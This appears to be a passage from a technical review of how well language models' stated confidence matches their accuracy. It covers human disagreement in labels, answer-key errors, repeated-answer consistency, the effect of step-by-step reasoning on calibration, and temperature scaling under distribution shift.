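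Cues in the answer options change what a calibrated confidence means. If a model gives 0.9 to the only well-formed ending of four, and such endings are right 90% of the time, its confidence is calibrated. But that confidence is about which ending a person wrote, and is weak evidence that the model knows what people do in everyday situations. A benchmark with four well-written endings removes the cue. Option probabilities may then spread out, as they should, but a model that has learned to state 90% on questions of this form would become overconfident. This would look like a failure to handle unfamiliar subjects, even though the missing cue caused it.

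An experimenter can test for this by splitting the familiar questions into those that several other models answer correctly without the context and those that they don't, then comparing the signed gap in the two groups. Grouping the questions by the tested model's own right and wrong answers would create an artificial difference, as it does when matching on difficulty.

### When people disagree about the answer

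Some questions have no single right answer. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes annotation errors, such as slips of attention, from cases where people use their best judgement and still disagree. A majority vote doesn't show which of these happened.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* argues that a majority vote is the wrong target for calibration on contested questions. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose an answer and a model gives it a probability of 0.6. The probability matches the share of people exactly, but the answer is marked correct under the majority-vote key. A model that matched human opinion this way on every question would have perfect accuracy but much lower confidence, so it would look underconfident.

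The paper shows the problem on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An oracle that gave each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it had an ECE of 0.25 on one part of the dataset. RoBERTa matched the majority on only 74% of the questions but had a better ECE, 0.14.

The paper proposes three measures that use the human shares. Let f_k be the model's probability for option k and h_k the share of people who chose it.

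- Distribution error = ½ × sum over k of |f_k − h_k|
- Entropy error = H(f) − H(h), where H(p) = −sum over k of p_k × ln(p_k) measures how evenly the probabilities are spread
- Ranking score = the share of questions on which the model puts the options in the same order as people do

If people split 60, 30 and 10 percent across three answers and the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the distribution error is 0.20. The entropy error is −0.29, so the model's distribution is more concentrated than the people's. The model ranks the answers in the same order as people do.

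Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. On most individual questions, the model's probabilities were still far from the human vote shares. Estimates based on 20 of the 100 votes came much closer.

The distribution error needs many votes per question. It is a proper scoring rule, as the paper calls it, only when the human shares are known. With a single vote, it reduces to 1 minus the probability the model gives the chosen option, so it rewards exaggerated confidence, as absolute error does.

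Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested whether a temperature fitted to single labels suits the full spread of human answers. One temperature came from a validation set with one label per question. Another came from the human shares on half of the test questions. Dogah then scored both on the other half, using a Brier score against the human shares. The single-label temperature did worse in all nine configurations:

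| Test questions | Models | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, pairs from the SNLI dataset | 3 language models | 0.045 to 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, pairs from the MNLI dataset | 3 language models | 0.074 to 0.134 |
| CIFAR-10H, photographs with about 51 votes each | 3 image classifiers | 0.002 to 0.003 |

These differences do not isolate the effect of the labels. ChaosNLI uses sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and only one of the two temperatures was fitted to such pairs. In five of the six language tests, that temperature also gave a lower ECE against majority labels, in one case 0.041 instead of 0.241. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference in questions. A fairer test would fit both temperatures to the same half of ChaosNLI. The language models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters, and matched the majority on only 50% to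 53% of the MNLI pairs.

### The case for keeping majority labels

The better target depends on what the confidence should predict. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) separates the probability that a model's answer is right from the share of people who would give that answer. They consider both useful, but warn that one set of probabilities cannot express both. If a model gives three options a third each, it may be predicting that people are evenly divided, or it may lack information about what people think.

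These quantities can differ widely. Suppose 60% of a large population would choose A on a two-option question, and the benchmark's creators pick the label by majority vote.

| What the confidence refers to | Right confidence in A |
|---|---|
| A random person chooses A | 0.60 |
| A wins a vote among 5 people | 0.68 |
| A wins a vote among 100 people | 0.97 |

The oracle had an ECE of 0.25 because it used the first quantity to predict something like the third. The ECE correctly showed that the human shares were poor estimates of the chance of matching the key, but that does not make the shares wrong. A person deciding how to phrase a sensitive message might well prefer them.

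Human shares also have practical weaknesses as a target. Baan and colleagues point out that most datasets record one label per question, that nobody knows how many votes are enough, and that careless annotators are hard to tell from people with unusual but reasonable views. The shares can also differ between groups, so an average over everyone may not describe any of them. Annotation guidelines could instead prescribe one consistent answer, which would remove legitimate disagreement.

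Majority labels are therefore a reasonable target for predicting whether an answer will count as right. They work best when enough people have voted to make the majority stable. Results on contested questions are worth reporting separately, using the individual votes, which Plank urges dataset creators to publish. The size of the effect on common-sense benchmarks is uncertain, because both ChaosNLI studies focused on sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI.

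### How far common-sense scores carry over

Even a benchmark with a fully correct answer key may measure something narrower than its name suggests. Gevers and Daelemans tested whether their 23 models' scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and Social IQa predicted performance on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge. The tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and tracking a character's false beliefs.

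Clear positive correlations appeared mainly for False Beliefs and for TRIP, which tests whether short stories are physically plausible. The results for Sarcasm were less consistent. A model's rank changed by six places on average between a benchmark and another task. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests and controlling for model size, model family and scores on tests of grammar and academic knowledge. However, the study included only 23 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

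Gevers and Daelemans got more favourable results from a different analysis, in which they fitted a prediction on five model families and applied it to the sixth. Adding common-sense scores to model size and the control scores raised R², the share of variation that the prediction explains, from −0.28 to 0.48 for accuracy on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. (A negative R² means that the prediction did worse than predicting the average for every model.) The gains were smaller or inconsistent elsewhere.

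The reworked benchmarks predicted the other tasks no better than the originals did. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, while WinoWhat, its paraphrased version, had a correlation of 0.35. Cleaning a benchmark can make its grading more accurate without improving how well its scores predict performance on other tasks.

The study measured accuracy, not confidence, so calibration could carry over better or worse than these correlations suggest. Showing that a model is well calibrated on common-sense reasoning in general requires testing it on several tasks with different formats, not just HellaSwag.

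### Accuracy close to 100%

A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.03. As with the model that always states 0.74, its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A model that states 100% on 95 answers, all right, and 40% on the other five, two of them right, is also 97% accurate, but all its errors are among the five answers with low confidence.

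| Metric | Always 100% | 100% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The two models differ by only 0.03 in ECE, even though one of them identifies every error. The difference would become obvious on a harder set. If accuracy fell to 60%, the model that always states 100% would have an ECE of 0.40. Its confidence had never responded to difficulty, but the familiar set was too easy to reveal this, so the shift would seem to have made its calibration much worse.

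Nearly solved benchmarks also leave few errors to study. A model with 97% accuracy would get about 38 of the 1,267 WinoGrande evaluation questions wrong. If 1% of the answer keys were wrong, about 12 right answers would also be marked wrong.

### Right once and right every time

Asking a model each question several times can reveal weaknesses that a single answer would miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

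From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that four tries at a question would all be right. If c of the six answers are right, it is

number of ways to choose 4 from c / number of ways to choose 4 from 6

One wrong answer in six lowers the estimate to 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the estimates for a family's four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers in a family right |
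|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of this fall occurs because 16 answers offer more chances to fail than one. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it answered inconsistently.

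A model that is right 97% of the time might fail 3% of the questions on every try, or might fail each question on 3% of tries. A confidence of 0.97 is calibrated in both cases, so calibration on single answers cannot distinguish them. But the chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly four times in a row is 97% in the first case and 89% in the second. Someone who runs the same task repeatedly needs to know which case applies.

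Answering one wording of a question correctly also did not reliably predict success on another. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one variant. Different models often failed the same variant, and 15 of the 18 models failed one spatial question. Shared failures can indicate a wrong answer key, but when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures, it judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly right.

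The study did not collect confidence numbers, but it found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. With a different automated judge, Anthropic's figure was 26%. The study did not label correct answers for doubt, so these figures do not show whether models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong.

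The results also provide little evidence about everyday tests as a whole, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and only four families specifically test common sense and physical reasoning. The method of repeating and varying each question would work just as well on WinoGrande or PIQA.

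### Checking the questions

Reading every question is expensive, so Land and Bikel use the answers of many models to decide which to read. Their approach comes from educational testing and models the chance that model m matches the key on question i as

c_i + (d_i − c_i) × σ(a_i × (θ_m − b_i))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the linear probe, θ_m is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i sets how sharply the chance of matching the key depends on ability. That chance is close to c_i for very weak models and close to d_i for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, first with d_i fixed at 1 and then at 0. If 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong.

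Of the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out merely subjective ones, 95% had wrong answer keys according to GPT-5.4's labels. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Both figures therefore measure agreement with another model. None of the seven benchmarks tests common sense.

Flagging also misses many faults. About 81% of the 874 flagged questions were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But the rest numbered more than 18,000, so they contained roughly 550 such questions, against about 700 among those flagged. A check therefore needs a random sample as well:

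1. **Flag questions using other models.** Run about ten strong models on the familiar and shifted sets, and flag each question on which most of them reject the key. Leave out the model under test, so that the audit does not favour its answers.

2. **Add a random sample of the unflagged questions.** Mix them with the flagged ones so that reviewers cannot tell which are under suspicion.

3. **Have people answer without seeing the key.** Ask at least five people to mark every acceptable option, and keep their individual votes. A separate reviewer should then read the questions on which they disagree with the key or each other. Answering alone is not enough. Of the 251 families in Humanity's First Exam whose original question at least three of four people had solved, reviewers still removed 115 for problems such as ambiguity, wrong keys and faulty variants.

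4. **Treat each fault according to its type.** Correct clear key errors and remove questions with no good answer. Report contested questions separately. If two options are equally good, either remove the question or accept both, in which case the option probabilities for the two should be added together.

5. **Test without the question text.** Report how far accuracy exceeds guessing on each set, since a difference between the sets could change calibration by itself.

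6. **Estimate the errors that remain.** Use the random sample to calculate how much of the signed gap they could explain, and publish the results before and after cleaning.

Suppose a team checks the 1,267 WinoGrande questions, flags 60, and finds and corrects 40 wrong keys among them. A random sample of 200 from the other 1,207 contains two more wrong keys, which implies about 12 in all, or 1% of the test. If a model has 97% accuracy on these two-option questions, the 12 wrong keys would add about 0.9 points of apparent overconfidence. But two errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the remaining errors could add as much as 3 points. A signed gap of 2 points on this test would therefore not be good evidence that the model is overconfident.

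## What step-by-step reasoning does to confidence

Studies disagree about whether writing out reasoning improves a model's calibration. Some compare models trained to reason with ordinary ones, while others vary how long a single model reasons. They also measure confidence in different ways, which explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four 32-billion-parameter base models. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, NonambigQA (unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google), and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a harder multiple-choice set. Each model reasoned about the question, then about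 its confidence, and finally chose one of ten confidence ranges from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0.

In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the answer options. The ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they picked the nearest one. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks answers, and two values can do that fairly well even if both are too high.

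Better accuracy does not explain the result. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 (0.209 against 0.246), even though it was right less often (57% of the time against 64%).

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for an answer and a confidence:

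| Reasoning supplied | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the reflection on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

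Cutting the alternatives and backtracking worsened ECE the most, to about the level seen with no reasoning. Explicit reflection on confidence mattered little. However, the edit is not a clean test, because GPT-4.1 left only the text supporting the final answer, and anyone shown a case without its counterarguments would have reason to be more confident.

Ordinary models also improved when their prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Two other models improved less. This suggests that the style of reasoning matters, but training seems to matter too. On LifeEval, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than chat models, although Michael and colleagues had asked both kinds to reason step by step.

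### The same two models on harder questions

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that the benefit depends on the task. They too compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, so the two studies can be compared. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and FreshQA, like SimpleQA, tests factual knowledge.

| Question set | Study | Accuracy, ordinary → reasoning | ECE, ordinary → reasoning |
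|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| FreshQA | Zeng | 35% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng | 5% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 |
| SuperGPQA | Zeng | 31% → 48% | 0.446 → 0.352 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Zeng | 39% → 63% | 0.411 → 0.217 |
| AIME | Zeng | 10% → 66% | 0.752 → 0.240 |

If both models were overconfident at every confidence level on AIME, their mean confidence would equal accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the reasoning one. On that assumption, the large improvement came from accuracy rising much more than confidence, which rose slightly, and not from the model becoming more cautious.

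R1-Distill learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Skywork-32B starts from R1-Distill and adds reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Skywork was less accurate than R1-Distill on AIME, at 51%, but its ECE was only 0.183. Its mean confidence was therefore also lower than R1-Distill's, and cannot have been above 70%. The AIME test used only 60 questions, each asked five times, but Skywork also had a lower ECE than R1-Distill on the other five sets that Zeng and colleagues tested.

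On factual questions, part of the apparent harm arises because the models answered different questions. The ordinary 32B model declined 2,492 questions across SimpleQA and FreshQA, while R1-Distill declined 76. ECE covers only attempted questions, so the ordinary model's score leaves out many that it would probably have got wrong. On the questions that both attempted, R1-Distill still did worse (0.640 against 0.591). The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 on both factual sets, so the problem may be limited to smaller models.

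It is less clear why R1-Distill improved on NonambigQA and got worse on FreshQA. The FreshQA questions were harder for it, and some rest on false premises. The two studies also asked for confidence in different formats, one using labelled ranges and the other a free percentage. The forced reflection on confidence is an unlikely cause, since removing it barely changed ECE on NonambigQA.

### Longer reasoning in one model

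Finding out whether a given model should think for longer requires varying that model's reasoning effort, rather than comparing it with another model. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. Averaged over the two models and five question sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more.

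Their abstract nevertheless reports that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. The main evidence is from questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals mean confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is a reason for concern about persistent errors, but confidence may also have risen on correct answers, where a rise can improve calibration. The claim about overall calibration should be limited to question sets like SimpleQA, where extra thinking adds little knowledge.

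*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It proposes that ECE falls with a little reasoning and rises again with a lot. The test used 47 trick questions, asked three times at each of four lengths set by the prompt. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Reasoning requested | ECE | Accuracy | Signed gap | Mean confidence implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.461 | +0.493 | 0.954 |
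| Two or three sentences | 0.104 | 0.732 | +0.249 | 0.981 |
| Step by step | 0.050 | 0.653 | +0.336 | 0.989 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.015 | 0.739 | +0.245 | 0.984 |

ECE rose and then fell, the reverse of the proposed curve, and was lowest with the most reasoning. The ECE figures cannot be right if they describe the same replies as the gaps, because ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. If the gaps are correct, the longest reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, entirely by raising accuracy. More than half of the study's replies were unusable, so the four rows may also cover different questions. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, and they give no good reason to think that long reasoning harms calibration.

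Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly large thinking budgets and reported growing overconfidence. The model read statements from climate reports and guessed whether experts had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. The study therefore measured how well the model judged the experts' confidence, rather than how confident it was in its own answers. A model that guesses "high" where the experts wrote "medium" overestimates their confidence, but it may still be quite unsure of its guess.

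Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower confidence, presumably because models write more about hard questions. Comparing answers by length therefore would not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. In their study, ECE stayed roughly flat up to 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait" to finished reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve.

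### Three mechanisms

The calibration drift paper attributes overconfidence to early commitment, in which the model settles on an answer in its first few words and the text that follows tends to agree with it. Suppose a model initially has the right answer on 70% of questions and would state 75% confidence. If further reasoning never changes the answer but raises confidence to 95%, the signed gap grows from 5 points to 25. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted that if all A are B and all B are C, then all C are A. It was 100% confident both without reasoning and after a brief chain of reasoning.

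Two other papers found evidence that models commit to an answer before they finish reasoning, though not that this affects calibration. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a linear probe can often predict the final answer from a model's activations before the reasoning begins, and that pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models usually settle on a stable, high-confidence answer well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

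A model can commit to an answer without being overconfident. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that its measure tracks the answer the model will eventually give, whether right or wrong. A model could be well calibrated if it committed more firmly to right answers than to wrong ones. Stated confidence can also keep changing after the answer stops changing. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point in its reasoning, but its confidence fell as it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him.

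A second mechanism is that a model assigns a higher probability to a conclusion after writing out the reasoning for it. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer MMLU questions directly and then step by step, and took the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. Reasoning raised ECE for five of the seven. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, and its ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11 because its accuracy improved. On questions where a model chose the same letter both times, accuracy could not change, and ECE rose for all seven models, including from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B.

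Step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's confidence even when the reasoning is wrong. One model was asked which option is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, but chose it anyway. The answer was correct, and the model gave it about 10 percentage points more probability than when it had answered directly.

Welch and colleagues tested this mechanism on 3,900 answers to questions about photographs. They masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed that answer's probability. The prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, rose from 0.141 to 0.475. It was 0.498 when the model answered without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So explicit mentions of the answer caused most of the drop in the ratio in this test.

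Exploring alternatives has the opposite effect because it gives the model reasons to lower its confidence. Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each tenth of its length and asked for an answer. On the two factual sets, reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as more of the reasoning was included, while ordinary models showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse. Part of this effect may come from wording. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds no consistent link between changes in confidence and the length of the reasoning, and traces those changes to particular expressions. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that ECE rose when they removed hedging words.

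### A second pass that criticizes the reasoning

If one-sided reasoning inflates confidence, asking a model to look for flaws might lower it. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer back to it in a new session. The mildest prompt asked only for the model's confidence. A stricter one asked it to identify flaws, and the strictest also left out the original confidence.

The two stricter prompts improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, most of all on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. o3-mini had answered one chemistry question wrongly with 95% confidence. The mildest prompt did not change its confidence, and the stricter ones lowered it to 75% and 80%. Claude also got the question wrong, but its responses to all three prompts described its reasoning favorably, and its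 confidence rose from 90% to 95%.

Zeng and colleagues used a second turn in the same conversation, in which the model evaluated its own confidence. The table gives ECE before and after that turn:

| Model | Type | AIME | SuperGPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.752 → 0.289 | 0.446 → 0.382 | 0.623 → 0.506 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.570 → 0.502 | 0.427 → 0.413 | 0.515 → 0.500 |
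| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 0.240 → 0.193 | 0.352 → 0.370 | 0.702 → 0.725 |
| Skywork-32B | Reasoning | 0.183 → 0.076 | 0.298 → 0.338 | 0.624 → 0.656 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.136 → 0.167 | 0.160 → 0.265 | 0.324 → 0.551 |

Ordinary models improved on all three sets. The reasoning models got worse on two, and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on all three. However, Mei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 improved on SimpleQA, so the instructions probably matter. A request to find flaws lowers the model's confidence, while a request to reassess its confidence may just lead it to reaffirm its first judgement. *CritiCal* (2025) found that repeated self-critique helped more on mathematics than on factual questions. A second pass is therefore not a safe default, but it is worth testing on the particular model and task.

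### Why the verdicts differ

Step-by-step reasoning can improve one measure of confidence and worsen another, even when everything else stays the same. Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems with and without step-by-step prompting. With reasoning, the prediction-rejection ratio fell from 0.432 to 0.219 when confidence was the answer's probability, but rose from 0.345 to 0.684 when confidence was the agreement among ten answers. Fu and colleagues, who found harm using answer probabilities, and Yoon and colleagues, who found a benefit using stated confidence, can therefore both be right.

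Agreement also has limits. Agreement's ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on photographs of pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break the calibration of agreement in base models, because a model may not be able to estimate the distribution of its answers before it reasons.

When a model's confidence hardly varies, its ECE depends mostly on its accuracy, so reasoning that helps it solve problems will improve ECE without making its confidence more informative. Across five question sets, Mei and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and ECE of −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran no ordinary models alongside the reasoning ones, so their finding that reasoning models are overconfident doesn't show that they are more overconfident than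 ordinary models. The benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues doesn't settle the comparison either, because it tested outside classifiers rather than the models' own stated confidence.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the stated confidence of reasoning models tracks correctness better than that of other models, especially on tasks where reasoning raises accuracy. The evidence is weakest for small models on obscure facts.

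### Common-sense questions

The most direct evidence on common-sense questions comes from StrategyQA, where Mei and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort barely changed accuracy or ECE. The flaw-finding prompt that hid the original confidence slightly raised average ECE on StrategyQA but lowered ECE on the two harder sets.

Results from neighbouring tasks are mixed. In MMLU subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, Fu and colleagues found that step-by-step answers were no more accurate, and often less so, while the probability assigned to wrong answers rose considerably. Yoon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved calibration on TriviaQA, which also needs little reasoning. Reasoning probably cannot raise accuracy much on everyday questions either, so any general rise in confidence would mostly add to the signed gap between confidence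 and accuracy.

### A test that varies only the length of reasoning

A team could find out how step-by-step reasoning affects its own model's confidence by using existing benchmark questions. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) used 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,290 from StrategyQA, which is enough to detect modest changes.

1. Choose one model whose reasoning budget can be set, and run every question at, say, 0, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Assign the budgets instead of sorting answers by their natural length, and record how many tokens the model actually used.

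2. Ask for confidence after the answer, in the same words at every budget. A number given before reasoning estimates the chance of solving the question, which *CALIBER* (2026) treats as a different quantity from the chance that a finished answer is right.

3. Sample ten complete answers per question at each budget, so that agreement can be compared with stated confidence. Record letter probabilities only as a diagnostic.

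4. Force a valid reply format. Mei and colleagues found that models completed fewer questions at higher effort, which would otherwise leave a different set of questions at each budget.

5. At the longest budget, cut the same reasoning off at several points and ask for an answer each time. Separate runs show what a user would get from a larger budget, while cutting one chain shows when its confidence changes.

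6. Add two versions of the reasoning with equal length, one that argues only for the chosen answer and one that also considers the other options. If their confidence differs, length is not the cause.

7. Sort the questions by whether the answer was right at each of two budgets, and compare confidence within each group.

These invented results for CommonsenseQA show why the last step is useful:

| 250 tokens → 4,000 tokens | Questions | Mean confidence |
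|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 950 | 88% → 93% |
| Wrong → right | 70 | 70% → 88% |
| Right → wrong | 30 | 72% → 84% |
| Wrong → wrong | 171 | 76% → 87% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.5%, but it raised mean confidence from 84.9% to 91.7%, so overconfidence grew from 4.6 points to 8.1. Both conditions used the same questions, so the 95% margin on that 3.5-point change is only about ±1.6 points. Confidence rose by 11 points on answers that stayed wrong and by 5 on those that stayed right, which made the remaining errors harder to spot from confidence alone.

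## Correcting confidence on one distribution and testing it on another

A confidence correction adjusts a model's confidence numbers to make them more accurate. Developers fit it to questions with known answers and then apply the same adjustment to every later question. They can test the correction on familiar questions to see how well it fits, then on shifted questions to see whether the adjustment is still the right size.

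### Three simple corrections

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score for each option by one positive number, T, before turning the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / sum over j of e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of option i. A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled questions kept out of training. Changing T does not change how the options rank by probability, so accuracy stays the same.

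Suppose a model always gives the option it picks a score of 3 and the other three options 0. It is right on 84% of familiar questions and 50% of shifted ones. The two fitted temperatures below are those that worked best for RoBERTa on SWAG and on HellaSwag in Desai and Durrett's tests, but the rest of the example is invented.

| Temperature | Confidence | Gap on familiar set | Gap on shifted set |
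|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 87% | +3 | +37 |
| 1.10 (fits familiar set) | 84% | 0 | +34 |
| 2.77 (fits shifted set) | 50% | −34 | 0 |

The temperature that suits the familiar set is far too low for the shifted one. Fitting a single temperature to an even mix of the two would give a confidence of 67%, which is 17 points too low on the familiar set and 17 too high on the shifted one. A real model usually gives less extreme scores to harder questions, which narrows these gaps.

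Isotonic regression uses a step function instead of the formula. It takes the share of right answers at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels whenever higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of the levels 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 11, 15, 13 and 17 of them are right. The shares are 0.55, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.85. Accuracy falls between levels 0.7 and 0.8, so the method merges these levels and maps both to 28/40, or 0.70.

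This method can lower confidence at one end of the scale and raise it at the other, and it needs only one confidence number per answer. But it fits many parameters instead of one, so it needs more labelled answers, and answers whose confidence levels are merged can no longer be ranked against each other. It is also no more reliable under distribution shift, because an answer at 0.9 still becomes 0.85 even if only 60% of such answers are now right.

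Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the right option during training. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes that probability toward 1. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and four options, the target is instead 0.9 for the right option and 0.033 for each of the others. The training loss is then lowest when the right option's raw score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.033), or about 3.3, and a wider gap raises the loss.

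### The founding experiment

Desai and Durrett tested temperature scaling and label smoothing on three pairs of datasets. In the first pair, SNLI and MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the second, Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and TwitterPPDB, it is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The third pair is SWAG and HellaSwag. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned each model five times on the first dataset of each pair, fitted the temperature to held-out questions from that dataset, and averaged the results. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE in percent, first on the familiar dataset and then on the shifted one.

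| Correction | SNLI → MNLI | QQP → TwitterPPDB | SWAG → HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 → 3.62 | 2.33 → 9.55 | 1.76 → 11.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.84 → 1.46 | 0.88 → 7.86 | 0.76 → 11.22 |
| Label smoothing | 6.38 → 4.50 | 6.11 → 8.91 | 8.81 → 2.14 |
| Both | 8.70 → 5.93 | 8.69 → 5.31 | 11.40 → 2.23 |

On SWAG, temperature scaling more than halved an already small ECE to 0.76%, which is close to what sampling noise alone would produce on about 10,000 questions. On HellaSwag, the same correction reduced a 12-point error by less than one point. BERT's results were similar. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.85% on SWAG and 12.83% on HellaSwag, slightly worse than the 12.62% on HellaSwag before scaling.

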